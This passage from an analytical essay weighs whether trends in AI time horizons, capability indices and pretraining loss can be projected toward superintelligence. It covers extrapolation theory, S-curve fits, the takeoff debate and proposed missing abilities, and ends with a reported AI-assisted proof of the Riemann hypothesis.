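Even a perfect formula would not help if the human times were wrong. The essayist Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they are bad enough to justify abandoning the whole chart. METR recruited people largely through its employees' professional contacts, and he estimates that each of the longer tasks had only about three successful timings. METR paid by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so most people could earn more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also found that about a third of the task groups he could identify had published solutions, which the models might have memorized. On the messiest half of the tasks, which were the most like real work, no model in the original study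 succeeded more than 30 percent of the time.

The usual defense is that such errors don't affect the trend. If every human time were three times too long, correcting them would cut every horizon to a third and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might be only slightly faster than METR's recruits on short tasks but much faster on long ones. Suppose specialists would also need ten minutes for a ten-minute task, but only two hours for a task that took the recruits ten hours. An apparent increase from ten minutes to ten hours, or 5.9 doublings, would then really be an increase to two hours, or 3.6 doublings. The true doubling time would be about 65 percent longer than the published one.

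Witkin is right that this could happen, but the checks so far suggest that the growth rate is more robust than he allows. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis ErnestScribbler posted in November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. One untested possibility is that stronger people took the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, the opposite of what Witkin fears.

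*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of problems, finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, a rate similar to METR's. Its estimates rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at the time was 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues also found lower scores but a similar upward trend on the messier half of METR's tasks.

The strongest evidence against a common rate of improvement comes from AI companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts suggest. Part of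 the gap may come from converting the index to hours, and part from tasks that nobody could have completed. Staff may also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement. Still, the company figures come from real jobs, and they leave the rate of improvement much less certain outside tidy software tasks than within them.

### Uneven ability

A single score works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and on the whole they are. For benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, Ho and colleagues' one number per model accounted for about 81 percent of the variation. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues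 take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

The models may also resemble each other because developers build them in similar ways and test them on similar things. IQ tests have the same limitation, since they summarize people fairly well partly because human brains are so alike. A scale that ranks models against each other may not compare them accurately with humans. Chess programs were superhuman long before any program could describe a photograph, and an average of those two abilities would have been a poor measure of either.

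METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet Opus 4.6, released nine months earlier, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. An index made up mostly of coding and mathematics could keep rising while weaknesses like these remained. A system with enough such weaknesses would not meet any definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

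### What the scales support

Nearly all of these objections leave the order of the models unchanged. Stretching an axis, taking its logarithm or changing σ doesn't affect which model ranks higher, and on both measures the best models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2023. The pace of progress on checkable software work is also roughly the same under quite different methods, with doubling times of several months. These results rule out the view that AI has only been getting better at a few memorized tests.

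Scores on the index do not justify statements such as "AI is now halfway to superintelligence" or "models are three times smarter than last year". A sceptic also cannot use the index's straight line to show that progress is merely steady, because the same data would curve on an equally defensible scale. Showing that general intelligence is accelerating requires a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences in intelligence, and nobody has one yet.

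The time horizon also cannot place problems that no human can solve, which undermines the other half of the premise, that the scale reaches superintelligence. The measure is based on how long skilled professionals take to complete a task, and Kwa and colleagues made sure that a human had completed each of their original tasks at least once. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so there is no completion time with which to measure its difficulty.

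The index doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, but it does require questions that the best models still get wrong. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 99 percent and one that scores 99.9 percent differ by 2.3 units, more than twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A few faulty questions would hide that gap. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale as long as a person or program can recognize a right answer.

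Chess ratings avoid both problems because programs can play each other. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, however far both players are above the human champion. This works because being good at chess means being able to win. But most of the tasks in a definition of superintelligence, such as running a company or choosing a research problem, have no opponent to beat and no agreed score.

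## When a trend may be projected forward

Even a perfect scale would describe only the models that already exist. The argument's third premise, that the trend will continue far enough, requires extrapolation. An extrapolation is more credible when the trend has a long record, a known cause, and inputs that can keep growing, and when the target is close to the data. A child who has grown six centimeters a year from age 5 to age 10 will probably grow about as much next year. Extending that trend to age 30 would make the child 120 centimeters taller. This projection doesn't account for children eventually growing no taller, and it covers four times as many years as the record behind it.

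### Fifty-three technologies

Between 1956 and 2013, the price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 to $0.82 per watt of capacity, in 2013 dollars. Nuclear electricity, which became commercial at about the same time, got two or three times more expensive, and the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether such histories can support forecasts. Using the cost records of 53 technologies, they made forecasts from various past dates, based only on earlier data, and compared them with what happened next. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to known points, since a curve can fit them all closely and still miss the next one.

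Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In their basic model,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, as when a factory discovers a cheaper process and keeps using it. A forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, can therefore go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive, and the forecaster has only an estimate of μ. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is

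K²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data, the typical error is about 1.05K one year ahead, 4.5K ten years ahead and 7.7K twenty years ahead. If K is 0.2, the forecast cost is typically off by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.4 after ten and 4.7 after twenty. These estimates are optimistic, because Farmer and Lafond saw signs that good years tend to follow good years, which makes the errors larger.

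They found that trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the price of solar panels would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013. Expert opinion has a worse record in at least one case, since experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

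So a steady technological trend deserves some trust. But Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and a cheaper solar panel still does the same job. For a model's time horizon to grow, the model has to complete longer tasks, which may require abilities that shorter tasks didn't test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, uses the rule of thumb that a trend may be projected about as far ahead as it runs back. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives this some support. Its two terms for expected squared error, one from future shocks and one from not knowing the true slope, are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that distance, the slope term is larger. METR's record of time horizons begins in 2019, so the rule would allow its long-run trend to extend to about 2034, and the faster trend that began in 2024 to extend only to about 2029.

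Knowing the cause of a trend improves forecasts less than one might expect. A common explanation for falling costs is that manufacturers learn by producing, which suggests forecasting costs from total past production rather than from elapsed time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Knowing the cause still helps a forecaster decide which inputs to watch.

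One such input in AI is training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that progress from better data could stall if AI-written text proves a poor substitute for human writing, since the internet holds a limited supply of it. However, their models were tiny by current standards, and they think better designs mattered mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a comparison of small models cannot show.

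### A working month and a working year

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50 percent time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so reaching them takes

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings and log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings.

The table gives the waiting time at the recent rate and at the seven-month rate that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

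| Target | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| Working year | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |

All four dates fall within the limits of Kokotajlo's rule. An error in the starting figure would shift them all by a fixed amount. In January, METR (2026) put the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, or four months at the recent rate. An error in the rate shifts the dates by more the further ahead one projects. The dates in the two columns differ by nine months for a working month and by 21 months for a working year.

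The projected dates have moved earlier as data have come in. METR's original March 2025 study projected that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a later post, used a doubling time of four months and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month at the end of 2027.

The trend might also steepen. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. This could happen because of the way errors compound. An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of its steps and repairs 90 percent of those errors can finish a task of about 690 steps half the time. If it repairs 99 percent, it can finish about 6,900 steps, and if it repairs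 99.9 percent, about 69,000. A modest improvement in the repair rate could therefore lengthen the horizon tenfold.

Neither target would be superintelligence. An AI with a horizon of one working year would complete about half the software tasks that take one skilled person a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* limits its own projection to "low-context" work, which needs little knowledge of a particular project. Human professionals could finish every task on the scale, so success would show that the AI can match a professional, but not that it can far exceed the best.

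Kokotajlo's rule does not allow projecting the same line as far as Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which amounts to at least 100,000 years of expert labor. The line would reach that standard about 17 doublings after the working year, in about 2033 at the fast rate and 2040 at the slow one. The projection also assumes that a century of labor differs from a week of it only in length, which no measurement supports.

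### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that has a limit often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The usual formula is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is halfway to its ceiling and begins to bend over. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and

f(t) ≈ L e^(k(t − t₀)),

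which is an exponential. When an S-curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, it is only 1 percent below that exponential, and at 10 percent of its ceiling it is 10 percent below. Time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so nobody could detect such a gap.

The height of the ceiling can't be estimated from the early data either. Raising L tenfold has no effect on the early part of the curve if the inflection point also moves later by ln(10)/k, which is one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same early data would therefore fit both a trend that levels off at 300 hours and one that levels off at 3,000 hours but has its inflection point a year later.

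Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used this ambiguity to challenge METR. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. The best models that month had horizons of less than three hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of less than six. They fitted the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence on the curve.

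Their preferred model treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from its basic training and one from its training in reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

In Ge and colleagues' model, each ability follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Multiplying the two curves produces what looks like one long exponential, because the second starts to climb as the first flattens. The model stayed close to METR's projection until about July 3, 2026, and then approached a plateau. Ge and colleagues presented it as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They acknowledged that it had more adjustable parameters than METR's model and that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it.

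Later measurements were strong evidence against the plateau. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, at least twice the ceiling that the simple S-curve implied. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR had changed some of its tasks by then, but not enough to explain so large a difference.

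The original exponential projection was also too low. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, a doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about six hours in November 2026. Growing from 50 minutes to 27 hours took about five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months.

Ge and colleagues can still reply that they predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, and that if one has occurred, it has added a third S-curve to the other two. That reply is consistent, but it makes the model much less useful for forecasting, because any amount of further growth would fit it. Their deeper point still holds, which is that a long exponential in technology may be a series of separate advances, each with its own limit. In that case, projecting the trend means betting that the next advance will arrive in time.

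Epoch AI used a better test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, checked how well each predicted later ones, then added a data point and repeated this. For its capability index, time horizons and mathematics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without training in reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for models with it. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test did not settle the rate of progress. It also could not show whether a plateau would predict better, because none of the eight curves levels off.

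### How long reinforcement learning can speed things up

Early in 2026, some forecasters had a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. The fast trend began when developers expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. At first, this training used a small share of their computing power. If it uses 1 percent, a company can expand it thirtyfold while raising total computing power by only 29 percent. Once it uses half, another thirtyfold expansion requires 15.5 times the total. The forecasters expected developers to run out of room for such rapid expansion in 2026 or 2027, after which time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months.

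Under this view, the fast period produces a one-time gain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old rate, and they then grow at the old rate from that higher level.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once. If Anthropic's speedup came from the same shift to reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year later, it is not evidence that progress keeps accelerating. The trend would then support projecting the current rate of improvement forward, but not a rate that keeps increasing.

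The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. This counts against the early end of the forecast but doesn't refute the reasoning, since the full return to the old rate was not due until 2027, and reinforcement learning might already be contributing less while something else makes up the difference.

### The pretraining record

Pretraining may have made up the difference. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss on a test text is the average of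 these values over all its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each 60 percent would have a loss of 0.51.

Scaling laws relate the loss to the computing power C used in training. Researchers find them by fitting a formula to many training runs, typically

loss = E + aC^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants and E is a floor that remains because some text is unpredictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the loss above the floor. If that part starts at 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each increase achieves less than the one before. A company that increases its computing power by the same factor every year should therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly.

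OpenAI's record shows the opposite pattern. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, partly to encourage AI developers to agree on common limits. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gives the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

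This is good evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit, although many people in 2025 thought it had. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the fast period had lasted only nine months. Kokotajlo's rule would extend that period to about August 2027.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. The figures discussed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fit this account, since the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole record, about 0.045 a year, may be a better guide than either line. It is roughly twice the slow rate and less than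 a third of the fast one.

Part of the break might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. Raschka wants to see the losses plotted against computing power instead of time, which would show whether OpenAI improved its methods or just used more computing power.

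Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's falling loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns later.

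Loss can even rise without a model losing any important ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. They also note that Pachocki himself raises the problem of the unknown floor, E. Without a value for E, nobody can tell how much improvement remains possible or what a model at the floor could do.

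### Straight lines found afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about superintelligence, made a more general objection to trend lines in a late 2021 debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the debate. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, with world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention before the invention itself, and the worse version is already useful.

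Yudkowsky answered that one can almost always find a smooth line afterwards by choosing what to plot. GPT-3 surprised many people, but its score for predicting a standard collection of text was close to the existing trend. A forecaster could have used that trend to predict roughly when a model would reach a given score, but not that the model would be able to write a usable program. Gwern made the same criticism and added that "progress is made out of stacked sigmoids" (S-curves), so a trend continues only if someone finds the next S-curve.

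Christiano replied that he was willing to predict things people care about, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on existing benchmarks, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. This is a fair demand, because a forecaster who names the measure in advance can't pick a convenient trend later. The trend in METR's time horizon, a measure named in advance, has held up reasonably well since March 2025, although growth was faster than the original rate.

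Yudkowsky's objection still partly holds, because we can predict a metric's future value without knowing which capabilities would come with it. When OpenAI published its models' losses, he wrote that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Time horizons are easier to interpret, since a horizon of 167 hours at least describes tasks that people recognize. But no one knows which horizon, if any, would come with the ability to make discoveries that the best human scientists could not.

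### Thresholds

A quantity can also rise smoothly and still produce a sudden change when it crosses a threshold. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After n generations, a starting population N₀ becomes

N = N₀kⁿ.

If k is 0.999, the neutron population falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from one value to the other without changing the individual neutrons.

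*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has such thresholds too. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, and they evolved to that size gradually. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, went to the moon. An AI might make a similar leap when it gains one last missing ability, such as better long-term memory, or when it becomes able to build better AI. The supplement says nobody knows how far away such a point is. A model three or four times larger might reach it, or getting there might take a new design and another decade of research.

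Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Small changes could therefore make their descendants much better at both, because evolution had not already made those changes. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find easy improvements early and leave fewer large jumps for later. Yudkowsky partly accepted this difference but did not think it implied that AI would gain breadth and depth at a steady pace.

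They also disagreed about AI that improves itself. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky thought that "before" might mean a month or even an hour, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when each neutron produces 0.999 more on average but grows when each produces 1.001. An Astral Codex Ten post described this comparison as confusing, because neutrons disappear, while an AI that makes one improvement keeps it even if the next takes much longer. The post also argued that after a long period of gradual progress, a forecaster needs specific evidence to predict an imminent jump.

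That puts the burden of proof in the right place but leaves open the possibility of a threshold. Christiano and Yudkowsky expect much the same steady growth before any threshold, so the smooth charts of the past five years give little reason to favor one view over the other.

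## Whether something essential is missing

Time horizons could keep doubling for years without producing superintelligence if it requires an ability that present methods cannot supply. The argument's fourth premise is that it requires no such ability. Critics have proposed candidates since the 1960s, and machines have acquired some of them.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers tended to treat any early success as the first step on a path they assumed would lead to their goal. He called this the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the claim that AI research has from the start been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress.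 Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon does get closer. At the top of a 30-meter tree, it has covered a little less than a ten-millionth of the distance. But it can't climb past the top of the tree, and its record of height gained, however regular, contains no sign of that limit.

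But a bad inference can still have a true conclusion, and early progress sometimes does lead to the final goal. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered 37 meters, and by 1919 larger and better airplanes had crossed the Atlantic. To judge whether a method will get that far, one has to know how it works and where it would stop working.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies about AI, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Deep Blue supports her view, since it didn't lead to a system that could hold a conversation. GPT-3 now looks like a counterexample, because its successors converse, write programs and operate desktop computers.

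Mitchell's objection was strongest when each program did only one thing. Today a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too, which is roughly what we would expect if there were a continuum. But this doesn't show that the continuum extends from ordinary office work to ability far beyond every expert. Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data would bring real understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

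### Extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to separate the two kinds of first step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. He used the notion to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
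2. If an extendible method produces it, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI above the human level.

The second and third steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Not every way of making intelligence is extendible. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but, as Chalmers remarks, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulating a brain in software has a similar limit, because a more accurate emulation is only a closer match to the same brain. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible, since researchers could improve the learning algorithm and prolong the learning. An opponent could reply that humans are at a limit of possible intelligence, or at the limit of what humans can build. Chalmers found neither very plausible but did not rule them out.

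His definition leaves out how far a method can be extended. Tree-climbing can be extended too, but only to the top of the tallest tree. The same question applies to each method behind recent AI progress.

Adding senses is not by itself an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. There are few useful senses to add, and a developer can add each one only once. The controlled comparisons also found that vision widened the range of a model's work but hardly improved its reasoning. Most tools have similar limits. A search engine, for example, added less to exam scores as the models improved. Tools that check work, such as code interpreters and proof checkers, are more promising because developers can use them to improve training.

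Larger training runs are the clearest example of an extendible method, although each further tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less. A model trained to predict human writing need not level off at human ability, despite a common worry that it must, because doing the task perfectly would take more than human ability. For example, a chemistry paper may give the name of a new compound and then its measured melting point. To predict that number reliably, a network would need a better theory of melting than the chemists had, since they had to measure it. Nobody knows whether training on text gets a model that far in practice.

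Developers can keep extending reinforcement learning as long as they can find harder problems and a way to check the answers. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player this way. Reinforcement learning has the clearest record of exceeding experts, but because it can't reward answers without a check, it works best on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results someone can check easily and reliably. If an essential ingredient is missing, its absence is most likely to show in tasks that can't be checked this way.

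### A rule for judging the candidates

Dreyfus thought the obstacle had always been common sense. Mitchell agrees that common sense matters, and takes it to include a basic grasp of space, time and causes, as well as the ability to abstract and draw analogies. But she observes that the term has come to mean whatever current systems lack. Under that definition, the claim that machines lack common sense can never be wrong, because an ability stops counting as common sense as soon as a machine has it.

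Dreyfus was more useful when he made specific claims, which are easier to test than most claims about common sense. He argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and the AI pioneer Seymour Papert mocked him for it (Papert, 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*). Dreyfus was wrong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

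A claim that something essential is missing deserves weight if its proponent defines the ingredient, names a task that systems without it will fail, and does not redefine the ingredient after such a system succeeds. The proponent may still conclude that the task never needed the ingredient, but should then name another task in advance. Optimists who answer every failure with "the next model will do it" should also say which model and what would change their minds.

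### Learning on the job

A model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent loses what it worked out in one session unless something records it. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this his main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who had never touched the instrument. He argued that people become valuable at work by building up context and correcting small failures over months.

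This candidate does well under the rule because it predicts that an agent, no matter how able, will be about as good at a job in its sixth month as in its first week.

Notes have helped models more than Patel's saxophone analogy suggests. In Anthropic's card-game test, they helped the stronger model more, so at least one form of learning from experience has improved without any change to the basic design. But that test doesn't show whether notes would be enough in a job that lasts for months. When Epoch AI tried models on its own employees' work, all of them fell short of what it expects of an employee. This fits Patel's prediction, but the models may have fallen short because they lacked other skills. A cleaner experiment would leave one agent in the same job for six months, let it keep its notes, and then compare it with a fresh copy given the same tasks.

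Developers also have a substitute for learning on the job: they can train the next model to correct the last one's mistakes. This is much slower than the way a new employee learns, but every copy of the new model gets the resulting skills at once, whereas an employee can't quickly pass a skill on to a million colleagues.

### Data efficiency

By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as much text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people, which he considered a fundamental problem. A model with this weakness would likely fail in any field with few examples to learn from.

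François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, had already turned a related idea into a test. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and designed the ARC puzzles so that each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from very little evidence. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first set in December 2024, using a great deal of computing power. Harder sets followed, and GPT-6 Astra now has a nearly perfect score on the third, ARC-AGI-3. Chollet wasn't moving the goalposts by replacing the tests, because he kept his definition of intelligence and called o3's result an important advance.

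Those scores show that a trained model can learn a small new task quickly, but the original training still takes a lot of data. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, needed very few robot recordings to learn to move objects, but only after training on a vast amount of video. Developers can compensate for poor data efficiency by using more data where it is plentiful or where software can generate it, as with programs and games. There is no similar supply of data on peace negotiations or very rare diseases. Poor data efficiency therefore looks like less of a barrier to exceeding experts in some fields than to exceeding them in virtually all fields, as most definitions of superintelligence require.

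### Hierarchical planning

Yann LeCun holds that models which produce one token after another cannot do hierarchical planning, which means planning at several levels of detail. His usual example is a trip from New York to Paris. The traveler first thinks of getting to the airport, then of finding a taxi, and leaves the movements of arms and legs until they are needed. LeCun has also argued that these models' errors must accumulate, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

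The argument that errors accumulate predicts that agents will fail on long tasks, but in software, at least, the length of tasks they can complete has kept growing. Agents write a plan in ordinary text, work on one part, test it and revise the plan. This may be a clumsy form of hierarchical planning, but it lets agents correct their errors, which the argument doesn't account for.

The time horizons make the evidence look more complete than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from a plan that human mathematicians had supplied decades earlier. The comparison of ability profiles mentioned earlier put planning actions among the weakest abilities of AI systems, though developers have since replaced the models it covered. LeCun can also fairly say that he was thinking mainly of the physical world, where he proposes that machines use a world model to plan. That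 version of his claim is about tasks for robots and remains open.

### New ideas, and the mathematics of 2026

Doubts about whether models could have new ideas were hard to test until mathematicians tied them to particular problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, gave the clearest example. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes him as saying in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else a new link between areas that nobody had connected. In October, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI. He had said both what kind of new idea was needed and which problem required it before the hypothesis was proved.

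The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard smooth estimate of that number. One statement equivalent to the hypothesis is that, for every x from 2,657 upward,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π),

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

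On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. His statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, traces the argument back to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In its simplest form, the method counts N points by constructing a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at each of them, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so

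N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

More repetitions put a tighter limit on N. But finding a repeated zero means taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge found a toy problem in which two quite different ideas combined, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repetitions with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

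He released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. By the next day several checking programs had accepted it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and exploits no loophole in the software.

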